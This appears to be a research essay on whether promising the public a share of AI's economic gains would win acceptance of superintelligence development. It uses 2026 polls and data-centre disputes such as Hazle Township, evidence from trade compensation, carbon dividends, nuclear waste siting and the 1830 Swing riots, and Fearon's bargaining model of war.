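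When the Collective Intelligence Project offered a choice between a society with guaranteed jobs and shorter hours and one with a guaranteed income, 52% chose the jobs and 39% the income. Those who chose jobs talked about identity, purpose and social connection. Even people short of money preferred jobs, except those who disliked the job they had, who were about evenly divided. Only 27% of respondents thought their own job was a good one, so they seem to have valued what work could offer more than what their own jobs did. A government could perhaps provide some of that in other ways, but a monthly payment alone would not.

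For an average American with a relative risk aversion of 2, no amount of money makes up for an extinction risk above about one in seven. The pollsters didn't define "high risk", but anyone in the 33% who meant a risk above that level should refuse every offer.

Unlike other objections, distrust makes people value the offer of a share less. Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI system Claude, commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. A share that comes from a company and passes through a government therefore depends on two institutions that few respondents trusted with those decisions. Among the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents, the most common worry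 about a fund for AI wealth was corruption (49%).

A developer who could credibly promise everyone new medicines might win more support than one who promised cash, though no poll has compared the two. In Anthropic's survey, 48% of people put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. That fits Jones's estimate that people should accept far more risk for longer lives than for higher consumption.

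### Support for sharing the gains

Sharing the gains from AI is popular, at least in the abstract. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about forcing AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund, and 69% were in favour (TNW, *Most Americans now say the public should own half*, 2026). Support was still 64% when the question mentioned that Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, backed the proposal (InvestmentNews, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows*, 2026).

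The wording probably raised support. People who hear one proposal and no objections tend to agree with it, and support drops when they have to choose. *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) describes another Verasight survey from that month, in which 1,000 adults ticked the AI policies they would ask their politicians to adopt. A tax on AI to fund a dividend was the most popular, but only 39.9% ticked it.

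None of these questions measures whether a share would make people more willing to let development go ahead. A truck driver who expects to lose his job might want half of the companies' stock and also want the companies to stop. Someone else might support the transfer as a punishment. Fortune (2026) comes closer to supporting the claim that a share would increase acceptance. It reports a poll in which 69% of workers believe AI can create more opportunity than it eliminates, and argues that workers don't want to stop the technology but want a plan that ensures the gains are shared. But this argument is the article's interpretation, and workers could oppose stopping the technology and want the gains shared without one view depending on the other.

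A popular fund could also be too small to change anyone's view of whether the risk of superintelligence is worth taking. Sanders describes his as worth roughly $7 trillion. Divided among about 340 million Americans, that is $20,600 each, which would pay about $1,000 a year at a 5% return. This would raise a woman's consumption of $40,000 a year by 2.5%. If the dividend were her only gain from superintelligence, then by the formula for the risk a selfish person should accept, she should accept at most about a 0.4% risk of death.

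In the international survey, when asked why society should share AI's benefits, 46% said that AI is built on shared human knowledge, 32% wanted compensation for lost jobs, and another 13% thought people should be paid for the personal data that trained it. The Project reports no answers about compensation for a risk of disaster, which is how Bostrom and colleagues defend universal benefit. This suggests that people who want a share have other reasons in mind.

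The respondents also did not clearly favour paying everyone. If the budget was limited, 55% would give more to fewer people in real need, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused the poverty. A very rich world could afford to pay everyone and give more to those in need, but paying everyone a small equal sum in the early years would go against what most respondents said they wanted. They were also inconsistent about cash. For their own community, 57% wanted free public services and only 10% wanted direct payments, but 67% wanted a global fund to send money straight to people. The Project suspects that respondents want public services but don't trust governments to provide them.

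### Experiments on what changes people's minds

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling people about an assured share of AI's gains makes them more willing to let development continue. Two experiments come close, in different ways.

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied a nearly representative sample of 1,041 working-age British adults and gave some of them direct experience of generative AI. Those participants felt no more at risk than the others and liked the technology better, but they also supported more progressive social policy. Political scientists have often argued that people demand redistribution because they fear automation. Here the demand rose while attitudes to AI improved, so support for redistribution is a poor measure of hostility to AI. The experiment offered nobody any redistribution, so it didn't test whether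 redistribution changes attitudes to AI.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether good news about AI changes policy views in a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effects on the environment became more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-based technology. This is the best sign that promised benefits can soften opposition. But the benefit was environmental and went to everybody, and participants only had to read a message in an online survey. People might react quite differently to a payment from a company they distrust.

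Researchers could cheaply test whether a share changes public acceptance. They would describe the same plan to build superintelligence to four groups, promising one an assured share of the benefits, another independent safety checks, a third both, and the last neither. Each person would then say whether the plan should go ahead. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would require about 1,570 people in each. Researchers could also vary who guarantees the share to measure how much distrust reduces its effect.

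### Consent as the condition

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on development until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. It does not mention a share of the gains. The Future of Life Institute lists 71,390 signatures for it. The Statement's introduction lists dangers including economic obsolescence, extinction, and the loss of freedom, dignity and control. When the Institute announced the Statement, it complained that companies were pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

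A developer could provide universal benefit without asking anyone. Under the Statement, the public may refuse, and a developer would then have to stop even after offering every person a fortune. This right to refuse matters most to people whose objection is moral or concerns control. A larger payment would not address their objection, but their vote would count as much as anyone else's.

A share could still help win the public buy-in that the Statement requires, so someone could sign it and support universal benefit too. But the Statement also requires scientific agreement, which public acceptance of a generous offer could not replace. Nor does it specify how to measure strong public buy-in. Some readers would accept a bare majority in the developer's country, while others would want a majority in every country. If the public in the developer's country could decide alone, the people of Azerbaijan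 would have no more say than they have now.

### Data centres in 2026

Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI, have made this disagreement local. In 2026, some towns refused them and some developers offered money.

On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters rejected development. It also reports an estimate, from a group opposed to data centres, that the industry and its allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Opponents had put many of the measures on the ballot themselves, so the 77% comes from places where feeling was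 already strong. Even so, the national figure is not much lower, with 72% of Americans in the ABC poll opposing a new data centre in their community.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) ran under an exaggerated headline that all ten states had voted to ban data centres. Many measures cap the electricity a site may use, typically at 25 megawatts, or stop new approvals for a period such as 180 days. Others require voters to approve large projects. Opponents mostly asked for limits and a say in large projects. Some measures dealt with the terms of local incentives, but the National Law Review does not mention any that demanded a payment for each resident.

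Developers still offered payments. Hoplamazian (2026), in *Want an Animal Shelter?*, lists a $10 million donation for a recreation centre in Saline, Michigan, bonuses of $50,000 for teachers in a Louisiana parish, and $15 million for an animal shelter in Texas. The table shows three places where both the terms and the status of the decision are known.

| Place | What the developer offered | What happened |
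|---|---|---|
| Hazle Township, Pennsylvania | $10,000 to each household, and up to $120 million for local services | Officials had already refused; a court upheld the refusal and the developer appealed |
| Gregg Township, Pennsylvania | A $1.5 million fire truck, money for training and about $1 million a year to the township | Officials approved the project with 31 conditions, over strong opposition |
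| De Soto, Kansas | $1,000 a year in credits to each household for ten years | The company is working out with the town how to distribute the credits |

The closest thing to a test of a payment to everyone is in Hazle Township, where NorthPoint Development wants to build up to 15 data centre buildings on about 1,300 acres. Officials rejected the plan on zoning grounds in November 2025. In June 2026 residents began to receive letters promising $10,000 to each of the township's roughly 4,500 households if its leaders approved the project (PhillyVoice, *A data center developer is offering $10,000 payments*, 2026). The typical household earns $60,000 a year, so the offer was worth two months' income.

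The offer seems to have changed few minds. Most residents interviewed by The Wall Street Journal said they could use the money but would still rather not have the data centre. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher, thought his house would lose more value than the $10,000 offered. A larger payment might answer that objection, since a 4% fall in the price of a $250,000 house would cancel out the current one. Other objections were not about the size of the payment. Tom's Hardware's *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households* lists dislike of AI, distrust of AI moguls and local officials, and worries about noise, water and energy costs. Ashley Bahrt, who campaigned against the project, told reporters that the money did nothing about the project's size or environmental effects, and some residents called it a bribe, according to IBTimes UK's *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers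 Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens* (2026).

Hazle may still get data centres. The township's supervisors found that their zoning rules did not cover them, imposed a 180-day moratorium and began writing new rules. The Times Leader's *Hazle Twp. residents debate proposed data center ordinance* (2026) describes a meeting on a draft that would allow data centres in an industrial district. Many speakers wanted officials to judge each project separately. One of the few who supported the draft as written was Greg Judd, the president of an electrical construction company that has gained from data centre work. That share may explain his support, although people who like building also tend to choose his trade. If the township approves NorthPoint's plan, it will be hard to tell whether the money or the legal need for new rules was the reason.

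In Gregg Township the money went to the local government. WKOK's *Gregg Township Approves Conditional Use For Data Center* reports that the supervisors approved the project unanimously, although residents were worried about their health, property values and their rural community's future. The county commissioners gave it conditional approval by two votes to one in December, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *Union County commissioners take next step toward data center near Allenwood* (2026). The payments may have persuaded the officials, who also won 31 conditions on issues such as noise and water. The residents did not really accept the project but were unable to stop it.

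These cases are weak evidence about what a share can do. Developers probably offer the most money where people are angriest, so payments could look useless in a comparison between towns even if they help. The offers were also small. The $10 million for Saline's recreation centre is about 0.02% of the $43 billion cost of the data centre nearby. Each offer was a fixed sum or a donation, with no stake in the data centre's earnings. Janine Yorio, whose company wants to negotiate recurring payments or shared ownership for people living near data centres, says it has signed up more than 11,500 people. Resident's *AI Data Centers* (2026), a profile whose author later did paid work for the company, adds that the company guarantees them no benefits.

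Data centres are also an imperfect comparison for superintelligence because a town that refuses one avoids the noise, even if the developer builds elsewhere. A town that refused superintelligence would be in as much danger as before, so its residents might as well take the money. That should make an offer more effective for superintelligence, unless people see that only a collective refusal would work.

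### Opposition as a brake

If public opposition slows dangerous projects, paying people to drop it could make everyone less safe. Some advocates of sharing openly want AI to move faster. Byrne proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain because he fears an American-style "tech-lash" and wants British firms to adopt AI more quickly. OpenAI, which builds the systems that opponents want to slow, proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, according to Business Standard.

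Opposition has some effect. Resident quotes an estimate by the research service Heatmap Pro that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of planned data centres amid local opposition in 2026. Projects fail for many reasons, so opposition can't have caused all of these cancellations.

The formula for acceptable risk shows how a share could mislead even a careful person. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 12% risk of killing everyone, and that a share would multiply a woman's consumption by ten. With relative risk aversion of 2, her present life is worth 6 and the share adds 0.9. Never building superintelligence is worth 6 to her, and building it now is worth 0.88 × 6.9, or about 6.07, so she accepts. But suppose two more years of safety work would halve the risk. Waiting would then be worth 0.94 × 6.9, or about 6.5, less a little for the delay. She is right to prefer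 building now to never building, but if she therefore stops objecting, she may lose the better option of waiting.

One reply is that opposing data centres is a poor way to restrain AI. Voters limited electricity use and building size, and a developer can obey a 25-megawatt cap without testing its models at all. The National Law Review notes that the limits make existing data centres more valuable because they will face fewer new competitors. That could strengthen the companies people want to restrain. Protests over electricity bills also end when somebody pays the bills, whether or not AI is any safer.

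It is also unclear whether people who gain from AI stop wanting rules. In Anthropic's survey, the 6% who use AI daily both at work and at home were much less likely than others to want development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. These enthusiasts chose to use AI, so their views may not show how others would react to a payment. Brodeur and colleagues ran an experiment that showed people a benefit, and support for regulation fell. This gives some experimental support to the worry that sharing the gains would weaken public pressure for regulation, while the survey evidence against it is only correlational.

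The design of the share could reduce the danger. A government could withhold the money until independent inspectors had approved the system, which would give people who wanted the money a reason to insist on the inspection. A public fund that owned half of a company's voting stock could also vote for a delay. But its income would come from the company's profits, so citizens who depended on it would have some of the same reasons to hurry as the shareholders they replaced.

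## Evidence from trade, carbon taxes, waste sites and farm machines

Hardly anyone has tested whether a promised share changes what people think of AI, but governments have compensated people for other disruptive changes for decades. Researchers have measured how payments affected opinions or votes when imports closed factories, carbon taxes raised the price of petrol, and officials asked a few places to host nuclear waste. In a fourth case, English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in 1830. Labourers who lost work to the machines got little compensation, but some had other ways to earn a living.

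### Trade and the welfare state

Free trade brings small gains to millions of shoppers and heavy losses to workers in a few industries. After the Second World War, Western governments opened their markets while expanding unemployment pay and other social protection. The political scientist John Ruggie named this compromise "embedded liberalism" in 1982. According to the theory that grew out of his work, people who stood to lose from trade accepted it because governments would redistribute some of the gains to them. This is the closest historical parallel to the claim that people will accept superintelligence if they get a share of its benefits.

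Jude Hays, Sean Ehrlich and Clint Peinhardt tested the theory in 2005 by combining opinion surveys from rich democracies with data on government spending. People were less opposed to trade where governments spent more on programmes for workers whom imports might harm. But a comparison between countries can't establish that the spending was the cause. A small country that depends on exports may have both a generous welfare state and a public that tolerates imports, for reasons unrelated to compensation.

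*Does Compensating the Losers Increase Support for Trade?* (Ehrlich and Hearn, 2014) avoids this problem by using a survey experiment. It noted that earlier research had supported many links in the argument but had rarely tested the crucial one, whether compensation increases support for trade. In the experiment, learning about help for displaced workers made respondents more favourable to trade. This is the most direct evidence for the theory, but it shows how people react to reading about a programme, which may differ from how they react after losing a job and applying to one.

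Trade Adjustment Assistance is a US programme that offers retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, matched every application to the programme from 1996 to 2004 with layoffs and presidential votes in 3,111 counties. Voters punished the president's party much more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially to offshoring, than for jobs lost in other ways. Between 2000 and 2004, however, the punishment was milder where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for help.

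Voters can forgive a president and still want tariffs, so that result doesn't mean that the help made anyone more accepting of trade. In surveys that followed the same Americans over several elections, those more exposed to trade-related layoffs became more protectionist, but this had little or no effect on how they voted for president in 2012, 2016 and 2020. The government also didn't choose at random which workers to certify, so the places that got more help may have differed in other ways.

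Voters may also reward a government for taking their side, whether or not it pays them. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 did not raise employment in the American industries they protected, yet people in places with many workers in those industries became more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2020. People who want a government to defend their industry may see a cheque as a sign that it has given up on them.

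Compensation also works only on objections that concern income. Ehrlich (2010), in *The Fair Trade Challenge to Embedded Liberalism*, argued that compensation depends on people opposing trade because it threatens jobs and wages. Many critics instead object to pollution or to working conditions in exporting countries, and unemployment pay addresses neither. Compensation also doesn't address the objections of people who oppose AI because they fear losing control of it.

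The Harvard economist Stantcheva found something similar in large surveys and experiments on how Americans think about trade. The best predictor of support was the belief that trade makes the economy more efficient. People who worried about its unequal effects did not necessarily support it less, but they wanted more redistribution. In Britain, support for redistribution likewise rose while attitudes to AI improved. If people don't oppose a change because of its unequal effects, reducing those effects won't increase their support.

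Congress also let the American programme's authority lapse in July 2022. The government stopped certifying new groups of workers, although the imports whose effects the programme was meant to soften continued.

### Carbon dividends that people didn't notice

A carbon tax makes fossil fuels more expensive. To win support for it, some economists propose returning the money in equal payments, known as a carbon dividend or rebate. Most households would gain, since rich people burn more fuel and so pay more of the tax. The dividend is very similar in form to a universal share of the gains from AI, because everyone gets a regular payment regardless of need.

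*Limited evidence that carbon tax rebates have increased public support* (Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2022) examined Canada and Switzerland, then the only countries with such rebates. Canada's federal government introduced a carbon tax of 20 Canadian dollars per tonne in 2019 in provinces without a carbon price of their own. About 80% of households got back more than they paid. The researchers surveyed residents of five provinces five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before, during and after the first payments. The first survey had 3,313 respondents, and 899 of them completed all five.

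Support for carbon pricing barely moved. In Ontario, where people received the rebate, it ended within two percentage points of where it began. In Saskatchewan it rose by five points, to 32%. Party loyalty mattered far more. At the end, 81% of Liberal supporters in Saskatchewan favoured carbon pricing, compared with 13% of Conservatives, although the rebate did not depend on how anyone voted.

Just after the first rebates went out, only 55% of respondents in Ontario and 75% in Saskatchewan correctly believed they had received one. The table shows how much people in each province thought their household had received and the true average, in Canadian dollars.

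| Province | What people thought they got | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan | $268 | $444 |
| Ontario | $149 | $217 |
| Alberta | $83 | $0 |
| British Columbia | $63 | $0 |
| Québec | $54 | $0 |

The government paid the rebate as a credit on one adult's income tax return, where it was easy to miss. To test whether telling people about it would raise support for the tax, researchers showed a random half of 605 respondents in Ontario and Saskatchewan a mock-up of their own tax return with the correct rebate. These people raised their estimates of the rebate, but their support for the tax did not change. They also became more likely to think that the tax cost them more than the rebate returned, which was false for most of them. This shift was concentrated among Conservatives. People who had never compared the tax with the rebate may have assumed, on seeing the rebate, that the tax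 must be larger.

The Swiss scheme had been running for over ten years, and even fewer people knew about it. Each resident received 5.35 francs a month in 2019 as a discount on health insurance. In a survey of 1,050 people, 12% knew that the money went back to the public, and 85% didn't know about the discount. The researchers asked a random half to fetch their insurance form, then showed them where the discount appeared. This group's support for the existing tax rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest effect, but their support for raising the tax didn't change. In June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have increased both the tax and the discount.

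The Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), a Canadian research group, reported that the Canadian government planned to make its carbon tax rebate more visible. The government then began paying the rebate directly to households four times a year. In April 2025, after a long opposition campaign against the consumer carbon tax, the government ended both the tax and the rebate. High inflation also hurt the tax, so its end doesn't prove that visible payments have no effect. But regular payments to most households did not create enough political support to save the tax.

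### French voters who misjudged their gains

In France, people rejected a carbon dividend before any had been paid. The government dropped its plan for steep carbon tax increases after the Yellow Vest protests, which began in late 2018. Shortly afterwards, Douenne and Fabre asked a representative sample about a tax whose revenue would be returned equally to every adult (*Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, 2022). According to Douenne, 70% of households would have gained financially, but only 10% supported the policy. So at least roughly six in ten would have gained from it but did not support it.

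Economists usually explain such opposition by selfishness or by a dispute over who should bear the costs. Douenne and Fabre proposed a third explanation, that people expect to lose even when they would gain. Respondents overestimated what the carbon tax would cost them, wrongly thought it would hit the poor hardest, and doubted that it would help the environment. Because opinions and beliefs influence each other, Douenne and Fabre gave randomly chosen respondents information about the scheme, and found that those whose beliefs changed also changed their minds about the tax. In an earlier version, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (2020), they estimated that correcting all three beliefs would be enough to produce a majority in favour.

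This supports the claim that a share can win people over if they believe in it. But very few did, and only a small minority changed their minds when they saw the information. Those who revised their beliefs leaned towards pessimism, and opponents tended to dismiss good news about the tax. Douenne and Fabre conclude that pessimism causes opposition and also results from it, because people who dislike a policy look for reasons to think it will hurt them.

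A developer who promised a share of the earnings from superintelligence would face the same circular problem, because the people whose support it most needed would be the least likely to believe the promise. It would also have less evidence to show them. A French household could in principle use its fuel bills to work out its gain, but nobody can look up what superintelligence will earn.

### Nuclear waste and the price of consent

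In 1970 the British social scientist Richard Titmuss argued that paying people for blood weakens their sense of civic duty, so they may give less. Most economists disagreed, assuming that payment adds a second motive to civic duty and so more people will give. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) tested these claims in Switzerland, where the government was looking for a place to bury nuclear waste.

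One candidate site was near the village of Wolfenschiessen in central Switzerland. Researchers asked 305 residents whether they would accept the waste repository, and 50.8% said yes. When the researchers repeated the question and added that parliament had decided to compensate everyone in the host community, acceptance fell to 24.6%. The offers went up to about $8,700 per person a year, and their size made no difference. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) also reports a second survey of 206 residents, in which acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

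Frey and Oberholzer-Gee called this motivation crowding-out. Many residents thought that the waste had to go somewhere and that accepting it was their duty as citizens. Once they were offered money, the decision became a sale, which they didn't want to make.

The mechanism can be written as a model. Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, use one in which a resident chooses a level of support *s* to maximise

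*p*(*s*)(*b* − *e* + *r*) + *m*(*s*, *r*) − *c*(*s*).

Here *p* is the chance that the project goes ahead, *b* its benefit to the resident, *e* the harm it does her and *r* the payment. The term *m* is the moral satisfaction she gets from supporting something worthwhile, and *c* is the effort that support costs her. A larger payment raises her support only if

∂*p*/∂*s* + ∂²*m*/∂*s*∂*r* > 0.

The first term, which is positive, is how much a little more support from her improves the project's chances. The second is how much an extra euro changes the satisfaction she gets from supporting it. If money reduces that satisfaction, the second term is negative, and the payment reduces support when the second term is larger in absolute value than the first.

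The first term is usually small because a single voter is unlikely to decide the result. Suppose her vote has a 1% chance of deciding a village referendum and the payment is €500 a year. Voting yes is then worth €5 a year to her, and if she would give up more than that to avoid feeling bought, she votes no. In a national or worldwide vote on superintelligence, one vote might have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, so a promised income of $40,000 a year would make voting yes worth four cents a year. The formula for acceptable risk therefore describes someone who decides alone. A voter can ignore her own gain and vote for what she thinks is right with little expected loss. People do sometimes vote for their own financial gain, though they have little reason to.

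Simora and colleagues tested whether compensation raises support for German power lines, which carry wind power from the north to the rest of the country. Most Germans support renewable energy, but many object to pylons near their homes. About 7,000 households considered a hypothetical referendum on a new line in their neighbourhood. A third received no offer, a third read that their community would receive €100, €250 or €500 per household each year, and the rest read that the same sums would go directly to each household. The community offer had no significant effect on support, while the household offer reduced it.

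The community result went against the researchers' prediction. They had expected the payment to raise support without offending anyone, because German law requires communities to spend such money on nature and landscape, so nobody would profit personally. They suggest two reasons why the household payment backfired. It may have crowded out people's wish to help the energy transition, or it may have alerted them to a danger they hadn't thought about, since people aren't usually paid to accept something harmless. The experiment did not settle which, and the two explanations have different implications for AI. A third of Americans already see a high risk of extinction, so if the second explanation is right, they would learn little from an offer of compensation. The offer might alarm people who had not been worried.

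In the model, crowding-out can also stop once the sum offered is so large that moral satisfaction no longer matters. Nobody knows how large that is, but the Swiss offers were far larger than the German ones and still failed.

### Payments that helped

*Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities*, however, reports limited evidence from a 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin that offering incentives seemed likely to raise local support for a nuclear waste facility and reduce opposition. The researchers thought incentives unlikely to work unless officials first met certain conditions in choosing the site. Simora and colleagues discuss a study by Cohen and others, which also found that payments to communities had a small positive effect in most of the European Union, though not in Germany.

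*Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised choice experiment in which people became less favourable to nuclear power when they faced the prospect of a waste repository nearby. Some were free-riding, wanting the electricity but not their share of the burden, and economic incentives reduced this. The version published in 2024 concludes that such incentives combined with a local referendum could solve the siting problem. People may take an offer differently when they can reject it, because it is then part of a negotiation rather than a consolation for a decision already made.

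Events in Wolfenschiessen fit this better than the survey does. In 1994 the village's voters approved the repository, which by then came with an annual payment to the community. Voters in the wider canton of Nidwalden blocked it in 1995 and rejected a further step in 2002. The approval isn't a clean test of the payment's effect, since the village had debated the plan for years, but the survey did not predict the vote. Most Swiss still accept payment in principle. In gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, which covers the repository now planned, 71% of respondents agreed that the host region should get a reward, as long as it was not excessive. They seem to have had in mind a fair sum for a service, above which the money would look wrong, whereas under the usual logic of prices a bigger offer is always better.

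People can oppose a project even when offered money if they don't trust the institution running it. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 Nevadans about the federal plan to bury waste under Yucca Mountain. Offering a yearly payment did not significantly reduce opposition. Support depended instead on how serious people thought the risk was to future generations and whether they trusted the Department of Energy to run the site safely. Paying current residents doesn't protect their descendants or make the department more competent. The paper suggested strict federal standards and local control over how the repository operated.

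### Threshing machines in 1830

Farm labourers in southern England used to spend much of the winter threshing, which meant beating grain from the stalks by hand with a flail. Machines took over that work in the early nineteenth century, and there was little other farm work in winter. In the summer of 1830, labourers in Kent began breaking the machines. The unrest spread across much of the country, and protesters burned barns and hayricks and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Historians have counted nearly 3,000 incidents.

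In *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), the economic historians Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether farm machines caused the riots, since poor places might have had both. They used newspaper advertisements for farms and equipment to map where the machines were in use, and found that parishes with machines had more riots. To separate cause from coincidence, they compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were best suited to wheat, which grows well on heavy soil, so parishes with heavier soil adopted more of them. Those parishes also had more riots. The method assumes that soil affected unrest only through the machines, which is plausible but hard to prove, because wheat-growing districts may have differed in other ways.

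Labourers rioted less over machines where they could find other work, for instance near manufacturing towns. They rioted more where landowners had enclosed the common land, turning fields and pastures that villagers had shared into private property. The commons had given poor families somewhere to graze a cow or gather fuel, a form of support that did not depend on wages. People who had already lost it reacted much more strongly to losing their winter work.

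This is the best evidence among the four cases that an assured livelihood makes people more tolerant of a machine that replaces them, but it doesn't show that cash would do the same. A job in a nearby town came with a wage and a role in society, and the commons belonged to villagers by custom, whereas people who receive a payment depend on whoever pays it. Parishes paid poor relief, but this did not prevent the riots, and some rioters wanted more relief as well as higher wages.

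The government hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. The labourers lost the means to resist the machines, which does not count as acceptance by the definition used here. But the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale in the following years, because farmers had become wary of them.

Modern opinion on automation gives some support to compensating people who lose from it. In a survey experiment in the United States, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) found that when domestic automation destroys jobs, people put more weight on redistribution than on restricting the technology. When the threat comes from abroad, they lean much more towards restriction. Superintelligence built in California would be a foreign threat to almost everyone outside the United States. If the pattern holds in other countries, a promise of money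 would be least persuasive in the places that have no say over the project.

### How closely these cases resemble superintelligence

The four cases differ from the transition in who bears the cost, how fast it arrives and whether it could kill them.

| Change | Who bore the cost | Speed | Risk of death | Chance to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freer trade | Workers in some industries and towns | Years to decades | None directly | Elections |
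| Carbon tax | Everyone, a little | Rises year by year | None from the tax | Elections and referendums |
| Nuclear waste site | One community | Decades of planning | Small, but widely feared | Local or regional votes |
| Threshing machines | Farm labourers | About thirty years | Indirect, through poverty | None, since most had no vote |
| Superintelligence | Everyone | Possibly a few years or less | Could kill everyone | No agreed procedure |

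The carbon dividend is closest in form, but the Swiss rebate was only about 64 francs a year. Nobody would overlook a floor of $40,000, so low awareness of the rebate is a poor guide to how people would react to receiving the larger payment. The French result is more relevant, because people would have to judge superintelligence before anyone had been paid, and they may find a large promised payment harder to believe than a small one.

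Of these cases, nuclear waste raises fears most like those about superintelligence, but the bargain differs. A whole country gains from burying its waste in one place, and the safe majority can pay the exposed minority, whereas with superintelligence no majority is safe. Someone has to take the waste, since it already exists, but nobody has to build superintelligence, so fewer people are likely to feel a duty to accept it. Payment would then undermine less goodwill, but fewer people would agree without being paid.

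Some residents of Hazle Township called the data centre developer's offer a bribe, as some Swiss villagers might have done. The Canadian rebate, which went to supporters and opponents of the tax alike, was instead criticised as too small. Making a payment depend on people's agreement gives them a reason to say yes that an unconditional payment doesn't, but it also makes the payment look like an attempt to buy them instead of a right. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to defend universal benefit both as a right and as a reason to accept superintelligence. If the builders owe people a share for endangering them, they can't decently withhold it from those who object.

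People sometimes come to accept a policy by living with it, as has happened with charges for driving into city centres. Stockholm tried such a charge for seven months in 2006, and the city's voters then chose in a referendum to keep it. They had seen traffic fall, and they could have ended the charge by voting no. People could not try superintelligence for seven months and then vote to undo it. But a government could start paying a small AI dividend years before superintelligence is built, and people would at least learn whether the payments arrive.

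## Whether shared gains prevent violent conflict

A person who objects to superintelligence can vote or protest, but a government that fears a rival's superintelligence can also sabotage its data centres, blockade its chip supply or go to war. Bostrom argued that there would be less to fight over if everyone stood to benefit equally from any project's success. Political scientists have a theory of when two sides fight over something they could have shared, and it supports his argument only under certain conditions. Studies of civil wars and anti-poverty programmes show which kinds of sharing have reduced violence.

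### The deals that both sides prefer to war

Wars destroy things, so states would lose less by agreeing to any given outcome than by fighting to reach it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they don't agree beforehand.

In his example, two sides are dividing $100. If they can't agree, either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20). Any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so they could settle on anything from $31 and $69 to an equal split. These divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and the costs of war to A and B are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace when A's share is between

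*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war combined, so some deal exists whenever war costs anything. But the deal doesn't have to be fair. If B has only a 20% chance of winning, war is worth nothing to it ($20 in expected winnings minus $20 in costs), so it has no reason to fight even if A keeps everything. The girl's village in Azerbaijan, which can't threaten anyone, is in the same position.

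### A larger prize and a guaranteed minimum

Superintelligence would make the prize far larger. The table shows the shares one side could receive in a deal when the two sides are equally strong. In the last column, fighting costs nothing, but each side already has $10 and has logarithmic utility, so it would rather have a guaranteed share than gamble on winning everything.

| Prize | War costs each side $20 | War destroys a fifth of the prize | War is free, but extra money loses value |
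|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30–70% | 40–60% | 23–77% |
| $1,000 | 48–52% | 40–60% | 9–91% |
| $10,000 | 49.8–50.2% | 40–60% | 3–97% |

If war does a fixed amount of damage, a larger prize leaves less room for a deal, because the damage becomes trivial beside what the winner gets. If war destroys a fixed share of the prize, the prize's size makes no difference. Growth makes peace easier only in the last column, the case Drexler had in mind when he argued that vast gains favour sharing. That case doesn't fit governments that mainly want influence over other states.

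The effect of a guaranteed minimum depends on whether it is still paid after a war. If an agreement entitles the loser of a war to $10 of the $100 prize, the bargaining range under the assumptions of the last column narrows from 23–77% to 35–65%, because losing is less frightening. If a common fund instead pays each side $10 as long as neither starts a war, fighting costs each side $30 in Fearon's example, and the range widens from 30–70% to 20–80%.

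A share therefore discourages war best if the recipient could lose it by going to war. States could attach this condition to shares offered for joining a treaty, but it doesn't suit shares that people are owed as compensation.

### Bluffing and stakes that nobody can split

Both sides may misjudge their chances of winning. If each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of the $100 can satisfy both. In the example, a deal becomes impossible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%. If the prize is $1,000 and war still costs each side $20, that threshold falls to 104%, so two governments that each gave themselves a 53% chance would fight.

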